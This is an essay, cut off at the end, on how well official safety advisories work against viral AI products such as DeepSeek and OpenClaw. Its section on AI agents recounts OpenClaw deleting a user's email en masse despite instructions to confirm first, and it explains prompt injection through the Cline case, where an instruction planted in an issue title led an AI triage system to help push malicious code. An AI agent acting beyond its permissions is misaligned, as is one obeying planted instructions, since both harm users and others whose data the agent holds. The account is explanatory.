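# How well consumer safety advisories work against risky viral AI products

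## What a safety advisory is and how it is meant to change behaviour

A safety advisory is a public statement from an official body that warns of a product's risks and gives advice about it, but places no legal duty on the people who use or sell it. Data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies and financial regulators publish advisories about apps, connected devices and investments, sometimes within days of a product becoming popular. Because readers can ignore an advisory, it is useful only if it leads some people to install less software, remove more of it or configure it more carefully than they otherwise would. Governments now also issue advisories about AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf and can spread very quickly.

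### From general warning to ban

A general warning is the mildest official response to a risky product, and it does not name a specific product. For example, on 6 October 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities warned consumers that crypto-assets can be risky and that buyers may have little legal protection. *EU Supervisory Authorities warn consumers of risks and limited protection* (2025), a notice from EIOPA, the insurance and pensions authority among the three, advises consumers to learn about the product, check that the provider has EU authorisation and secure their wallet.

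A product warning names a specific product. Several authorities issued one about DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days of its launch in January 2025. The Dutch privacy regulator urged people to be very careful with the app, according to DutchNews' *DeepSeek banned from civil servants’ computers over spy concerns* (2025), and Poland's Personal Data Protection Office (2025) recommended caution while it examined the service. Some product warnings go further and tell people to stop using the product. Nam Seok, who directs investigations at South Korea's privacy commission, advised users to delete DeepSeek or at least to enter no personal information for the time being, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

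Removal from app stores is the next step on the scale. DeepSeek's apps disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores two days before Nam spoke, while the company worked with the commission on privacy protections. People who already had the app could keep using it.

An order requires a particular company to stop doing something. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to limit their processing of Italian users' data, with immediate effect. According to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Their response suggests that such an order can be hard to enforce against a foreign firm.

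A ban is the strongest measure, but it can still include an advisory. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, from late September, from updating copies already in use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) specifies that people who kept the software would face no penalty, though the department "strongly encouraged" them to switch. The ban was binding on the seller, while existing customers received advice and the knowledge that updates would soon stop.

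Regulators do not always move up this scale one step at a time. Within about three weeks, Dutch and Polish regulators called for caution about the same chatbot, Italy's regulator issued an order, and downloads were halted in South Korea.

### Who issues advisories, and with what power

Publishing advice takes much less legal power than forcing a company to stop. The EU financial authorities based their crypto warning on Article 9(3) of their founding regulations. Article 57 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives data protection authorities in the EU the general task of making the public aware of risks to personal data. The Garante needed a stronger power for its order. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* traces the order to Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows an authority to limit or ban data processing. Consumer regulators can face restrictions even on naming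 a product. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, must normally notify the manufacturer first. The Kaspersky ban was based on an executive order, a set of federal regulations and a long investigation, and it came seven years after the Department of Homeland Security had told federal agencies to remove the same software.

A single document from a cybersecurity agency can have different legal force for different readers. In July 2025, the Czech agency NÚKIB published its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) under section 12(1) of the country's Cyber Security Act. The warning took effect on publication for organisations with duties under that act. According to a separate NÚKIB warning about technology that sends data to China, such a warning is not a direct ban, but regulated organisations must include the threat in their risk analyses and respond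 with adequate security measures. The public is advised to think carefully. The document is therefore a safety advisory in the sense used here only for the public.

The same agencies also publish technical vulnerability notices, which identify a flaw, list the affected versions and point to a fix. These notices go to administrators whose job includes applying the fix, while consumer advisories go to people who may not know which version they have. Results from one audience are a poor guide to the other, and they vary even among professionals. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which notices about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, increased patching, and others in which notices to thousands of vulnerable web domains led to very few repairs.

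### The chain from warning to behaviour

Researchers who study warning labels have a standard model of how a message leads to action, called the communication–human information processing (C-HIP) model. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a sequence in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who must pay attention to it, understand it, reconcile it with existing attitudes and beliefs, feel motivated to comply, and then act on it. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) divides attention into noticing a warning and staying with it long enough to take it in, and stresses that processing can stop at any stage.

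A software advisory has trouble at the first step of this chain, reaching the user. The authority publishes it on its own website, which few users of a new app have any reason to visit, so its reach depends largely on journalists and social media. Wogalter and colleagues report that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space, and cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were using. An advisory usually appears well away from where users install the app.

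People may come across a warning without taking it in, and they become less likely to notice it each time they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. The EU's 2025 crypto warning followed similar publications in 2018, 2021 and 2022. People who know a product well also tend to see less danger in it and comply less with warnings. This gives regulators some reason to warn early, before users have had months of use without incident.

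How well people understand an advisory depends on its wording. Wogalter and colleagues list four components of an effective warning: a signal word such as "danger", a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and instructions for avoiding it. The instructions should be explicit, because someone can understand that an app is dangerous without knowing which setting to change. By that standard, the Korean advice on DeepSeek (delete the app, or enter no personal data) was better than the Dutch regulator's suggestion that people ask themselves whether they were willing to upload sensitive information.

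A reader who understands the advisory must also believe it and then act on it. Belief depends on the credibility of the source and on whether its earlier alarms proved false. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* adapts C-HIP to computer security and adds two elements relevant here, capability and interference. Capability matters because security advice often requires things that people cannot do. Interference is anything, from a technical fault to a deliberate attack, that keeps the message from arriving as its sender intended. Cranor also notes that users weigh a warning against the task they are trying to complete, and often choose the task.

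The final stage of C-HIP is behaviour, but with software the behaviour has to last. A user can reinstall a deleted app the following week, or set up a new phone and forget to restore the safer settings.

Suppose one million people use an app when a regulator warns about it. The percentages below are invented, and each is a share of the people who passed the previous step.

| Step | Share who pass | People remaining |
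|---|---|---|
| Regulator issues the warning | – | 1,000,000 |
| It reaches them | 40% | 400,000 |
| They notice it | 50% | 200,000 |
| They understand it | 80% | 160,000 |
| They believe it | 70% | 112,000 |
| They act on it | 40% | 44,800 |
| The change lasts | 75% | 33,600 |

Only 3.4% of users end up safer, even though none of these shares looks disastrous. Rewriting the advisory so that every reader understood it would raise the number of safer users to 42,000, while doubling its reach would raise that number to 67,200. Making the text clearer therefore helps relatively little if most users never see it.

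People do not always follow the steps in the table in order. Cranor describes her framework as a checklist and cautions that people may skip or repeat steps. For example, someone may delete an app because a colleague mentioned the warning, without reading it themselves. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because careful people are probably more likely both to notice a warning and to follow it. If so, the 33,600 would include many people who were already taking the smallest risks.

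Cranor also distinguishes active from passive communications. An active one interrupts the user, as when Firefox blocks a suspected phishing page until the user overrides the warning. A passive one is available but easy to overlook. Most advisories are passive and add no friction, meaning nothing a user has to deal with before carrying on.

### The route through intermediaries

An advisory can also affect people who have never heard of it, because employers, app stores, internet providers and developers can respond by blocking, removing or altering the product. This fits a long-standing view in the field. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) treats warnings as one of several ways to control a hazard, and Cranor reports that experts advise using them only as a last resort, when designers cannot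 remove the hazard.

Institutions restricted the use of DeepSeek after official warnings, and the restrictions did not depend on staff reading, understanding or believing those warnings. After the Dutch privacy regulator's warning, the digitalisation minister, Zsolt Szabó, barred civil servants from using the app. Charles University in Prague cited the Czech agency's warning when it banned DeepSeek's products for work on university devices and on private devices connected to its network.

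The chain still applies to the intermediary, because someone there has to notice the warning and find it convincing. But one security officer can act for thousands of people. In the hypothetical above, if employers of 100,000 of the app's users blocked it at work, they would affect about three times as many people as the advisory did directly. Those users would be only partly protected, since they could still open the app at home.

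An employer's block is an effect of an advisory only if the employer would otherwise have allowed the product or blocked it later. Szabó had his own worries about spying, and companies often act without official prompting. Meta and other technology firms banned the AI agent OpenClaw from work over privacy and reliability fears, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026).

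### What counts as an effect

An advisory succeeds if fewer people install the product, more people remove it, those who keep it choose safer settings, or the developer makes it safer. Any of these can happen without the others. One market researcher estimated that about 1.2 million people in South Korea used DeepSeek on their smartphones in a single week of January, before downloads stopped there. New installs could fall almost to zero without any of those people changing their habits. Surveys that ask whether people intend to be careful are even weaker evidence of success. Wogalter and colleagues consider real-world behaviour the best test of a warning, but concede that measuring it is often too expensive or risky. They also note that very few warnings in use have been evaluated at all.

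Even good data on behaviour can mislead without a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if there had been no warning. For *Restrictive Deterrence*, Silic, Silic and Oblakovic published a working PDF program on the software site SourceForge. When a user started the program, it displayed at random either a security warning or a neutral control message. Users quit in 63% of the 938 sessions with the warning and 10% of the 312 sessions without it, so the warning's effect was about 53 percentage points. A study with no control group would have overstated that effect. The result is weak evidence of how well a notice on a government website would work, because this was an active warning with an exit button.

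The gap is likely to be larger for viral products. Interest in a new app tends to rise steeply and then fade as the novelty wears off, and regulators tend to issue warnings when interest is near its peak. Suppose an app gains 100,000 users in the week before a warning and 60,000 in the week after. If fading novelty alone would have brought the figure down to 65,000, the warning accounts for only 5,000 of the 40,000 drop. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the warning's effect, when an app is growing so fast that installs rise even though the warning held them back.

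Other events can also obscure an advisory's effect. News coverage of a security flaw may frighten users and prompt the regulator to act at the same time. In South Korea, the advice to delete DeepSeek came together with the halt in downloads, so researchers cannot use later install figures to isolate the effect of the advice. Random assignment solves most of these problems, and researchers have used it with notices to owners of infected devices, but they cannot randomly assign who sees a national press release. For public advisories, they usually make comparisons with a similar product or country where no authority issued a warning, and these are reliable only to the extent that the products or countries are alike.

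### AI agents, skills and prompt injection

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions for its user, such as sending email, running programs or buying things, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including inbox, calendar and chat apps (Krebs on Security, 2026). Its claimed user count had passed three million by April 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). Such access is risky even without an attacker. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, described how OpenClaw began mass-deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. Users can also extend an agent with skills, which are add-ons that give it new abilities and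 often come from strangers. OpenClaw's users download them from a public repository called ClawHub. A malicious skill can let its author use the agent's access to files and accounts.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, message or file, and an AI agent that reads the material follows them as if they came from its user. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Krebs on Security describes a case from January 2026 involving Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used an AI system to sort incoming problem reports. An attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a particular package. After exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got malicious code into an official update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of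 computers without their owners' consent. The programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb is that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Many ordinary uses of an agent, such as answering email, involve all three. A person who installs a genuine copy from the official source can therefore still be harmed by a message the agent reads later.

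## The case for warning first

When a product reaches millions of people within weeks, officials have to respond before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Some legal scholars think a statement with no legal force is then the right first step, better than a rule or silence. Their arguments are mostly about putting pressure on companies, so they need some adapting to apply to consumer warnings.

### Wu's defence of threats

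Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, makes the boldest case for warning first in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argues that whether an agency should threaten companies, make a rule or decide a case depends on the state of the industry. He thinks threats make most sense under "high uncertainty", when the facts are unclear and still changing, as they are around a newly invented technology or business model. He finds them much harder to justify in a mature industry. Wu was disputing a common view among legal scholars that an agency that uses threats when it could make a rule or decide a case is abusing its power or making up for a broken procedure.

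Jerry Brito's hostile reply, *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), quotes Wu's reasoning at length. Wu argues that without threats, an agency facing a new industry can only make law or ignore the problem. Any law it makes will be based on poor information but is likely to last a long time, and court challenges will prolong the uncertainty. If the agency waits, companies may settle the industry's norms and business models with no public input. A threat lets the agency make its concerns known while the industry is still taking shape.

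Wu's main example is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' right to reach the applications of their choice. He had not made this a rule. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls, and in less than a month the company settled and paid $15,000.

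Wu also cites letters in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned sellers of "bamboo" clothing that it might be rayon. He believed that the letters led to enforcement against manufacturers. Brito checked the dates and found that the FTC had acted against four manufacturers in August 2009, before it wrote to 78 retailers the following January. In both of Wu's examples, formal action came soon before or soon after the threat, so neither shows what a threat achieves alone.

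Wu's definition of a threat also leaves out many consumer advisories. It covers warning letters, official speeches, interpretations and private meetings that give some notice that the agency may act, but not guidelines or reports. South Korea's advice to delete DeepSeek, which came while the regulator was negotiating with the company, fits the definition fairly well, but a notice that only tells buyers crypto-assets are risky does not.

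### Soft law and the pacing problem

Writers on "soft law" defend a wider set of tools. American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About Soft Law* quotes the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Braden Allenby, who define soft law as arrangements that create substantive expectations but "are not directly enforceable". Adam Thierer's *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (2020) lists agency guidance, voluntary codes, industry standards and "education and awareness-building efforts", the last of which is closest to a safety advisory.

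The main argument for these tools is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than legislators and regulators can respond. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalls discussions some 15 years earlier in which people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. By 2021, the United States still had no law specific to it. Thierer, in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), describes agencies as overwhelmed and adds that the First Amendment limits formal regulation of information services such as social media.

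Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer (2019), in *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, expect soft law to become the norm for a great many technologies, "for better or worse". Their forecast is about what governments will do and offers little evidence of whether the tools work. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programs on AI from around the world and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure the program delivered what it promised. The more effective approaches had some credible indirect means of enforcement and were perceived as legitimate. Marchant's example is stem cell research, where scientists follow agreed standards because the top journals will not publish them otherwise. A consumer advisory usually has the legitimacy of an official source but often lacks a comparable means of enforcement.

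### What each premise depends on

Defenders of advisories mention speed most often. An agency can publish an advisory in days, whereas a new rule normally requires hearings, public comment and a cost-benefit analysis. The advantage shrinks when the agency already has the power to issue an order, as Italy's Garante did with DeepSeek. Brito also notes that US law provides for expedited and emergency rulemaking. A quick advisory helps only if it reaches people while they are deciding whether to install the product or how to set it up.

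Advisories place little burden on agencies, but they can place a heavy one on the people and companies affected. Brito thinks Wu is inconsistent, because threats strong enough to change behaviour also do damage when they are mistaken. If each mistake does less harm but the agency makes more of them, there may be no net gain. The premise that advisories impose little burden therefore assumes that agencies choose their targets with some care.

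Acting on thin evidence is more contentious. Wu considers private threats especially useful when an agency does not yet know the facts that would decide an enforcement case, because a letter can stop the activity. Brito answers that an agency that lacks facts should investigate, and has many ways to do so, such as staff inquiries, workshops and formal requests for information. He also argues that officials who cannot predict an industry well enough to write a good rule cannot make a good threat either. But an agency can warn and investigate at the same time, as Poland's data protection office did with DeepSeek. A warning based on thin evidence is easiest to defend when people lose little by following it. "Do not give this app your bank password" would be sensible advice even if the suspected flaw did not exist, while "delete this app" might not be.

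According to Wu, an agency can usually retract a threat that proves unnecessary. Brito points out that Wu offers no evidence for this, and suspects that regulators would rather protect their reputations than admit a mistake. A retraction of a consumer warning also has to reach the people who acted on it. Someone who deleted an app in February may never hear that the regulator changed its mind in April. An advisory that names the affected version and the fix is easier to reverse, because it becomes obsolete when the developer releases an update.

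A warning also respects the user's choice. A programmer who runs an AI agent on a spare computer with no private data can read the advisory and carry on, while a ban would stop them. This argument is strongest when users understand the risk and bear it themselves. That was not true of Buckyballs, which Brito describes. These small, powerful magnetic balls were sold as a desk toy from 2009, and the company eventually put five warnings on the packaging and instructions, including one to keep the magnets away from all children. Adult buyers could read the warnings, but the reported injuries were to children who had swallowed the magnets. An AI agent with access to its owner's inbox raises a similar problem, because the inbox contains other people's messages.

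Finally, a public warning gives developers notice that rules may follow. According to *Regulation by Enforcement*, an article in the Southern California Law Review, press releases and speeches can indicate an agency's thinking and priorities. Marchant expects companies to respond because they want to avoid formal regulation, and cites the guidelines on self-driving vehicles that more than a dozen governments have issued. Soft law can also gain force without legislation if courts hold companies liable for ignoring an established standard or insurers refuse to cover them. But Marchant concedes that AI companies have less reason to follow guidelines that would reduce their profits. This reasoning also applies only if the developer accepts the agency's authority, and DeepSeek's developer did not do so in Italy.

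### When a cheap warning is worth issuing

The case for warning first does not require many people to listen. A simple calculation shows why:

*Net benefit = users × share reached × share who change their behaviour × expected loss avoided per person − value lost by people deterred needlessly*

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI agent has one million users and its default settings expose some of them to theft. A warning reaches 40% of users, and 2% of those, or 8,000 people, switch to safer settings. Each of them had a 1% chance of losing $2,000 over the next year, so together they avoid an expected loss of $160,000. Another 3,000 people, who were in no real danger, are scared into deleting an agent that was worth $20 to each of them over the year, a total loss of $60,000. The net benefit is $100,000, or $80,000 if the agency spent $20,000 preparing the warning. The warning was therefore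 worth issuing even though it made only 0.8% of users safer.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Where fewer people respond or hear the warning, it assumes that needless deletions fall in proportion.

| Assumption | People made safer | Loss avoided | Value lost needlessly | Net after agency's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 8,000 | $160,000 | $60,000 | +$80,000 |
| 0.5% of those reached respond | 2,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 | +$5,000 |
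| Warning reaches 5% of users | 1,000 | $20,000 | $7,500 | −$7,500 |
| Risk is a tenth as large | 8,000 | $16,000 | $60,000 | −$64,000 |
| Vague wording scares off 12,000 safe users | 8,000 | $160,000 | $240,000 | −$100,000 |

On these figures, the warning covers its cost if at least 0.4% of the people it reaches respond. If fewer respond, the agency wastes its $20,000 but does little other harm, because a warning that nobody follows does not scare anyone away. The large losses come from warning about a small risk or from wording that frightens the wrong people. If the danger is serious and the advice is specific, a low response rate is therefore a weaker objection to an advisory than it first appears.

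The same arithmetic shows how much evidence an agency needs. Officials who are unsure whether the flaw is real should multiply the loss avoided by the probability that it is. With the original figures, the warning breaks even at a probability of 50%, which is not a low threshold. If the agent could empty bank accounts and the expected loss per person were $200, a 5% probability would be enough. The size of the possible harm matters at least as much as the uncertainty of the facts, to which Wu ties the use of threats.

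### The cost of delay

The calculation compares a warning with doing nothing. The main objection is that the agency might otherwise have taken stronger action, and that a warning lets officials look active while they put off a harder decision. If so, the calculation should also count the harm that occurs during the delay against the warning.

That cost can be large. Suppose the agency could order the developer to make the safer settings the default, at no cost to users, and that this would save each of 300,000 exposed people $20 a year. The order would prevent $6 million of losses a year, or about $16,400 a day. A warning worth $80,000 would then do more harm than good if it delayed the order by more than five days. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that the agency would have issued the order, the warning could delay it by about seven weeks before the expected cost exceeded the benefit.

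Delays can last much longer. Nathan Cortez (2014), in *The Mobile Health Revolution?*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration relied on a 1987 draft policy on medical software for 18 years, never finalised it, and withdrew it in 2005 without replacing it. Eliantonio (2023), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*, raises the related concern that using soft law instead of legislation can undermine parliaments and neglect the public's views.

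The case for warning first is reasonable when no stronger measure is available. Thierer thinks that without soft law there would often be no governance at all. According to Marchant, people who held out for binding law on nanotechnology in the United States were still waiting 15 years later. The argument is much less persuasive when an agency already has the power to act, as several European data protection authorities did with DeepSeek.

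Another answer is that a warning should come before a binding measure, not replace it. Thierer describes hard and soft law as "symbiotic", and Wu's argument weakens as the industry settles and the facts become clearer. Even Cortez, whose *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) argues that threats can become weak defaults, accepts them as a short-term step towards binding action. His model is the FCC, which turned its position on internet access into binding rules, but only in 2010, six years after Powell's speech.

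This answer works only if the agency is ready to follow through on its warnings. Marchant's finding about credible enforcement suggests this. So does Wu's closing joke about Don Corleone, the mafia boss in *The Godfather*, who gets most of what he wants by threats and rarely has to carry them out. Brito finds the comparison damning but agrees that once one shop has burned down, the other shopkeepers cooperate.

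The FCC's record shows that a threat may fail when the agency's power to carry it out is doubtful. Madison River settled without admitting wrongdoing or conceding that the FCC had authority in the matter. When the FCC later acted against Comcast, a far larger company, Comcast went to court, and in 2010 the judges held that the FCC had no jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service under the Communications Act.

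A warning also takes more work than it seems to if the agency intends to act when a developer ignores it. The agency has to establish which law applies, collect evidence that would stand up in court and set aside staff for the case. It can publish the advisory before finishing that work, but if it never starts, developers have little reason to expect enforcement.

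## The case that warnings are too weak

Critics of safety advisories think officials should change the product rather than rely on users to change their behavior. A safer default setting protects everyone who installs the software, including people who never hear of an official warning. Much of the critics' evidence comes from finance, where regulators have long required firms to warn their customers.

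### What happened when firms had to warn their customers

In their joint report *Disclosure* (2019), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) and its Dutch counterpart, the AFM, criticize a standard tool of both regulators, the information and warnings that firms must by law give their customers.

The most striking example comes from the Netherlands, where lenders must include the words "Caution! Borrowing money costs money" in advertisements for consumer credit. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, declared the warning a success in 2009, because within six months more than 80% of the population could recite it. The AFM's own research, published in 2016, found that the warning had no detectable short-term effect on how often people clicked on lenders' banners, how they browsed, or what they chose when they asked for a quote. In a laboratory, people reported much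 the same attitudes to borrowing whether the advertisement carried the warning, a different warning or none. The research could not rule out a long-term benefit, but it found no measurable effect from a warning with far greater reach and recall than most advisories achieve.

Sometimes people already know what a warning tells them. Australian lenders must warn customers that small loans are expensive and point them to alternatives. Researchers working for ASIC interviewed 30 people who had taken out such loans or leased household goods, and most of them already understood the costs. They had an urgent need and few other options. "I'd be on the streets, homeless, if I didn't have this option," one borrower said.

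Clearer documents help less than one might hope. Researchers at Monash University asked 406 Australians to choose a home insurance policy using only the documents they were given. Of those who received a simple two-page fact sheet, 41% chose the best policy, no better than the result for the long version. In some groups, up to 42% chose the worst. The AFM ran a similar test in which 384 Dutch retail investors chose among three bonds, one of them plainly the best. Of those who read a three-page information document, 34% put all their money into the best bond, compared with 24% of those who read a four-page summary prospectus. Even with the better document, about two-thirds of investors made a choice that was at least partly wrong.

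The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider conclude more harshly that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good" (Ben-Shahar 2014, *More Than You Wanted to Know*). One of their reasons, which ASIC and the AFM adopt, is that simplifying a document does not simplify the decision. Leaving out most of the relevant factors may remove those that matter to a particular reader, but keeping them gives the reader too much to remember and weigh. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want policymakers to decide which problems need a serious response and then work out what kind would help. A reviewer in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* thinks they overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

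These findings only partly apply to safety advisories. A mandated warning appears in the advertisement or at the sale, so an advisory on a regulator's website probably starts at a disadvantage. But an advisory can tell people what to do. "Install version 2.3" requires no comparison between products, while "Borrowing money costs money" tells people something they know and leaves them to work out how to respond. The insurance and bond experiments are therefore better evidence against advisories that ask people to weigh risks than against those that name a fix. Even ASIC and the AFM consider disclosure necessary. They object to governments relying on it by default, and suggest rules on how firms design and distribute products as alternatives.

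### Herley's arithmetic

People may also ignore security advice because following it takes more effort than it is worth. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, makes this argument with simple arithmetic in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He starts from the observation that everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time and effort on it, usually repeatedly, but only the few who would have become victims benefit.

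Suppose an attack catches 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Spread over all users, the loss is six minutes per person per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow costs users more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. In general, advice is worth following only if:

*cost of following it < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm*

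Herley applied this test to the common advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spent ten hours clearing up, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day would take about 164 times as long. Herley valued the time of America's 180 million online adults at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. At that rate, following the advice would cost $15.9 billion a year to save $96 million worth of victims' time.

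He calculates that advice which halves the risk of phishing must take less than 0.36 seconds a day, but that is the limit for advice that removes the risk entirely. Halving the risk would justify only 0.18 seconds, so he understates his case.

Direct financial losses barely change the result. Herley put them at $60 million a year in the United States, or 33 cents per online adult, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Banks also absorbed most of these losses. Federal rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days, and several large banks promised full refunds.

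Each piece of security advice also adds to users' workload. The US government's computer emergency team offered home users 51 security tips, each leading to at least a page of text. Someone with limited patience can take on a new tip only by dropping an old one, so each advisory competes with all the others. Herley recommends that advisers estimate how many people an attack actually harms, concentrate on users at high risk, rank their advice by importance and remove what is outdated.

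### Where the arithmetic stops working

Herley's most dramatic figures concern habits that people must keep up every day, but many product advisories ask for something once. Suppose an AI agent's user needs ten minutes to switch to safer settings. At Herley's rate, that costs about $2.40. If the change removes the risk entirely, it pays for itself as follows:

| Chance of harm without the change | Loss at which the change pays for itself |
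|---|---|
| 1% | $242 |
| 0.37% (Herley's phishing rate) | $653 |
| 0.01% | $24,167 |

Even the last figure is plausible for an agent that can reach a company's files or someone's savings, though not for a bank customer with a right to a refund. The calculation also treats a tiny chance of ruin as equal to a small certain loss, but people who buy fire insurance knowingly pay more than their average loss to avoid a very large one. Herley is right that officials exaggerate when they describe only the worst case, but an average can also mislead.

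Ignoring a warning may be rational for a product's owner even when it harms other people. The owner of an infected camera may notice nothing while criminals use it to attack strangers, and an AI agent with access to an inbox can also harm people other than its owner. This is a reason to doubt Herley's conclusion that the advice is not worth following, but it does not show that advisories work, because the owner still has little to gain by following them. It is a better argument for fixing the camera or the agent.

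Warnings can also be partly responsible for a low number of victims. Herley found no evidence that a browser's certificate error, which appears when the browser cannot confirm a website's identity, had ever saved anyone from harm. He concluded that practically all such errors were false alarms. But he also observed that criminals avoided using faulty certificates because doing so would trigger the warning. If so, the warning had deterred one method of attack, a benefit that would not show up in a count of the people it saved.

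When a product is only a few weeks old, nobody knows how many users it will harm, so Herley's test cannot show whether an advisory is worth the effort of following it. The test does give officials a reason to ask little of users.

### Who is able to fix the product

A warning leaves users to fix the problem, though they are the people least able to do so. Most cannot read or repair an app's code, and they often cannot tell whether a setting does what its label suggests. If one million people each spent ten minutes changing a setting, they would use about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. A developer can change the default once in an update, which also protects people who install the product later. Karen Chester, then ASIC's deputy chair, made the same point about finance when she called for regulators to "rebalance the onus from consumers to firms", according to Money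 Management's *ASIC*.

The Therac-25, a radiation machine, shows what can happen when a manufacturer replaces a physical safeguard with warnings. In *The Mobile Health Revolution?*, Cortez describes how the machine gave patients in the United States and Canada up to 100 times the prescribed dose between 1985 and 1987. Its manufacturer had removed the hardware failsafes of earlier models and relied on software. Errors produced on-screen messages such as "MALFUNCTION 54", which the manuals did not explain. They appeared so often that operators stopped taking them seriously, and one patient died of an overdose after an operator had ignored several.

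Cybersecurity agencies have accepted this argument. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), two other American agencies and their counterparts in six countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. They ask manufacturers to make products "secure by design", with customers' security as a goal from the start of development, and "secure by default", with protections switched on when the product arrives and at no extra cost. Manufacturers usually publish hardening guides, which list the steps a customer must take to make a product safe. The agencies would prefer "loosening guides", which explain the risks of turning protections off.

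This guidance has no legal force. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary CISA pledge to work towards goals such as eliminating default passwords. The two officials who had led the programme left the agency in April 2025. The agencies had chosen the right audience, but they still relied on persuasion. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make many similar requirements compulsory for products with digital elements from December 2027. Britain has already turned a voluntary code for connected devices into law.

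### Cortez's answer to Wu

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, his direct reply to Wu, Cortez argues that inertia turns threats into weak defaults. Once an agency has issued informal guidance, it has no obligation to revisit the subject, and it often takes a tragedy or another massive failure to revive interest in regulation. By then the guidance may be badly out of date.

Cortez's main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which published a draft policy on medical software in 1987, partly in response to the Therac-25 deaths. It left the draft unfinished for 18 years, while software became essential to much medical equipment. When smartphones began to work as medical devices, the FDA again chose non-binding guidance, which it drafted in 2011 and completed in 2013. Cortez thought the agency was repeating its mistake, and noted that newer radiation software had caused accidents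 similar to those with the Therac-25.

Cortez accepts that an agency may know too little to write a good permanent rule. He proposes making binding rules easier to correct, for example by giving them an expiry date or a fixed date for review. This answers Wu's worry that early rules last too long. If the agency does nothing, a rule with an expiry date lapses, whereas an old advisory stays on the website. Ranchordas, who studies the regulation of innovation, similarly proposes experimental rules. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours regulatory restraint, wants future AI rules to have expiry dates and compulsory reviews.

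There is little evidence that moving from threats to binding rules works better. Cortez contrasts the FDA with the FCC, but the comparison is weak because the two agencies have different powers and regulate different industries. The FCC's binding internet rules also did not last. A court struck down the core of them in January 2014, and later versions were repealed, revived and then struck down in court in 2025. The example does show that an agency can move from a threat to a rule if it wants to.

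Expiry dates also have drawbacks. Under the first Trump administration, the US health department adopted a rule that put expiry dates on most of its regulations, including the FDA's (Serebrov, 2021, *Trump-era SUNSET Rule may be eclipsed*). The department withdrew the rule the following year and counted the staff time saved on reviews among the benefits (HHS, 2022). Reviewing one rule about AI agents would take far less work than reviewing thousands of old regulations, but an understaffed agency could still let a useful rule lapse.

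Binding action can also be too weak. Cortez reports that in 2011 the Federal Trade Commission acted against two apps that claimed to treat acne by flashing coloured lights from a phone. Their makers paid $1,700 and $14,924. Judging by the download figures and prices he gives, the apps had brought in roughly $3,300 and $23,000. Both penalties were smaller than the sales, so they would have done little to discourage other developers.

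### What binding rules may miss

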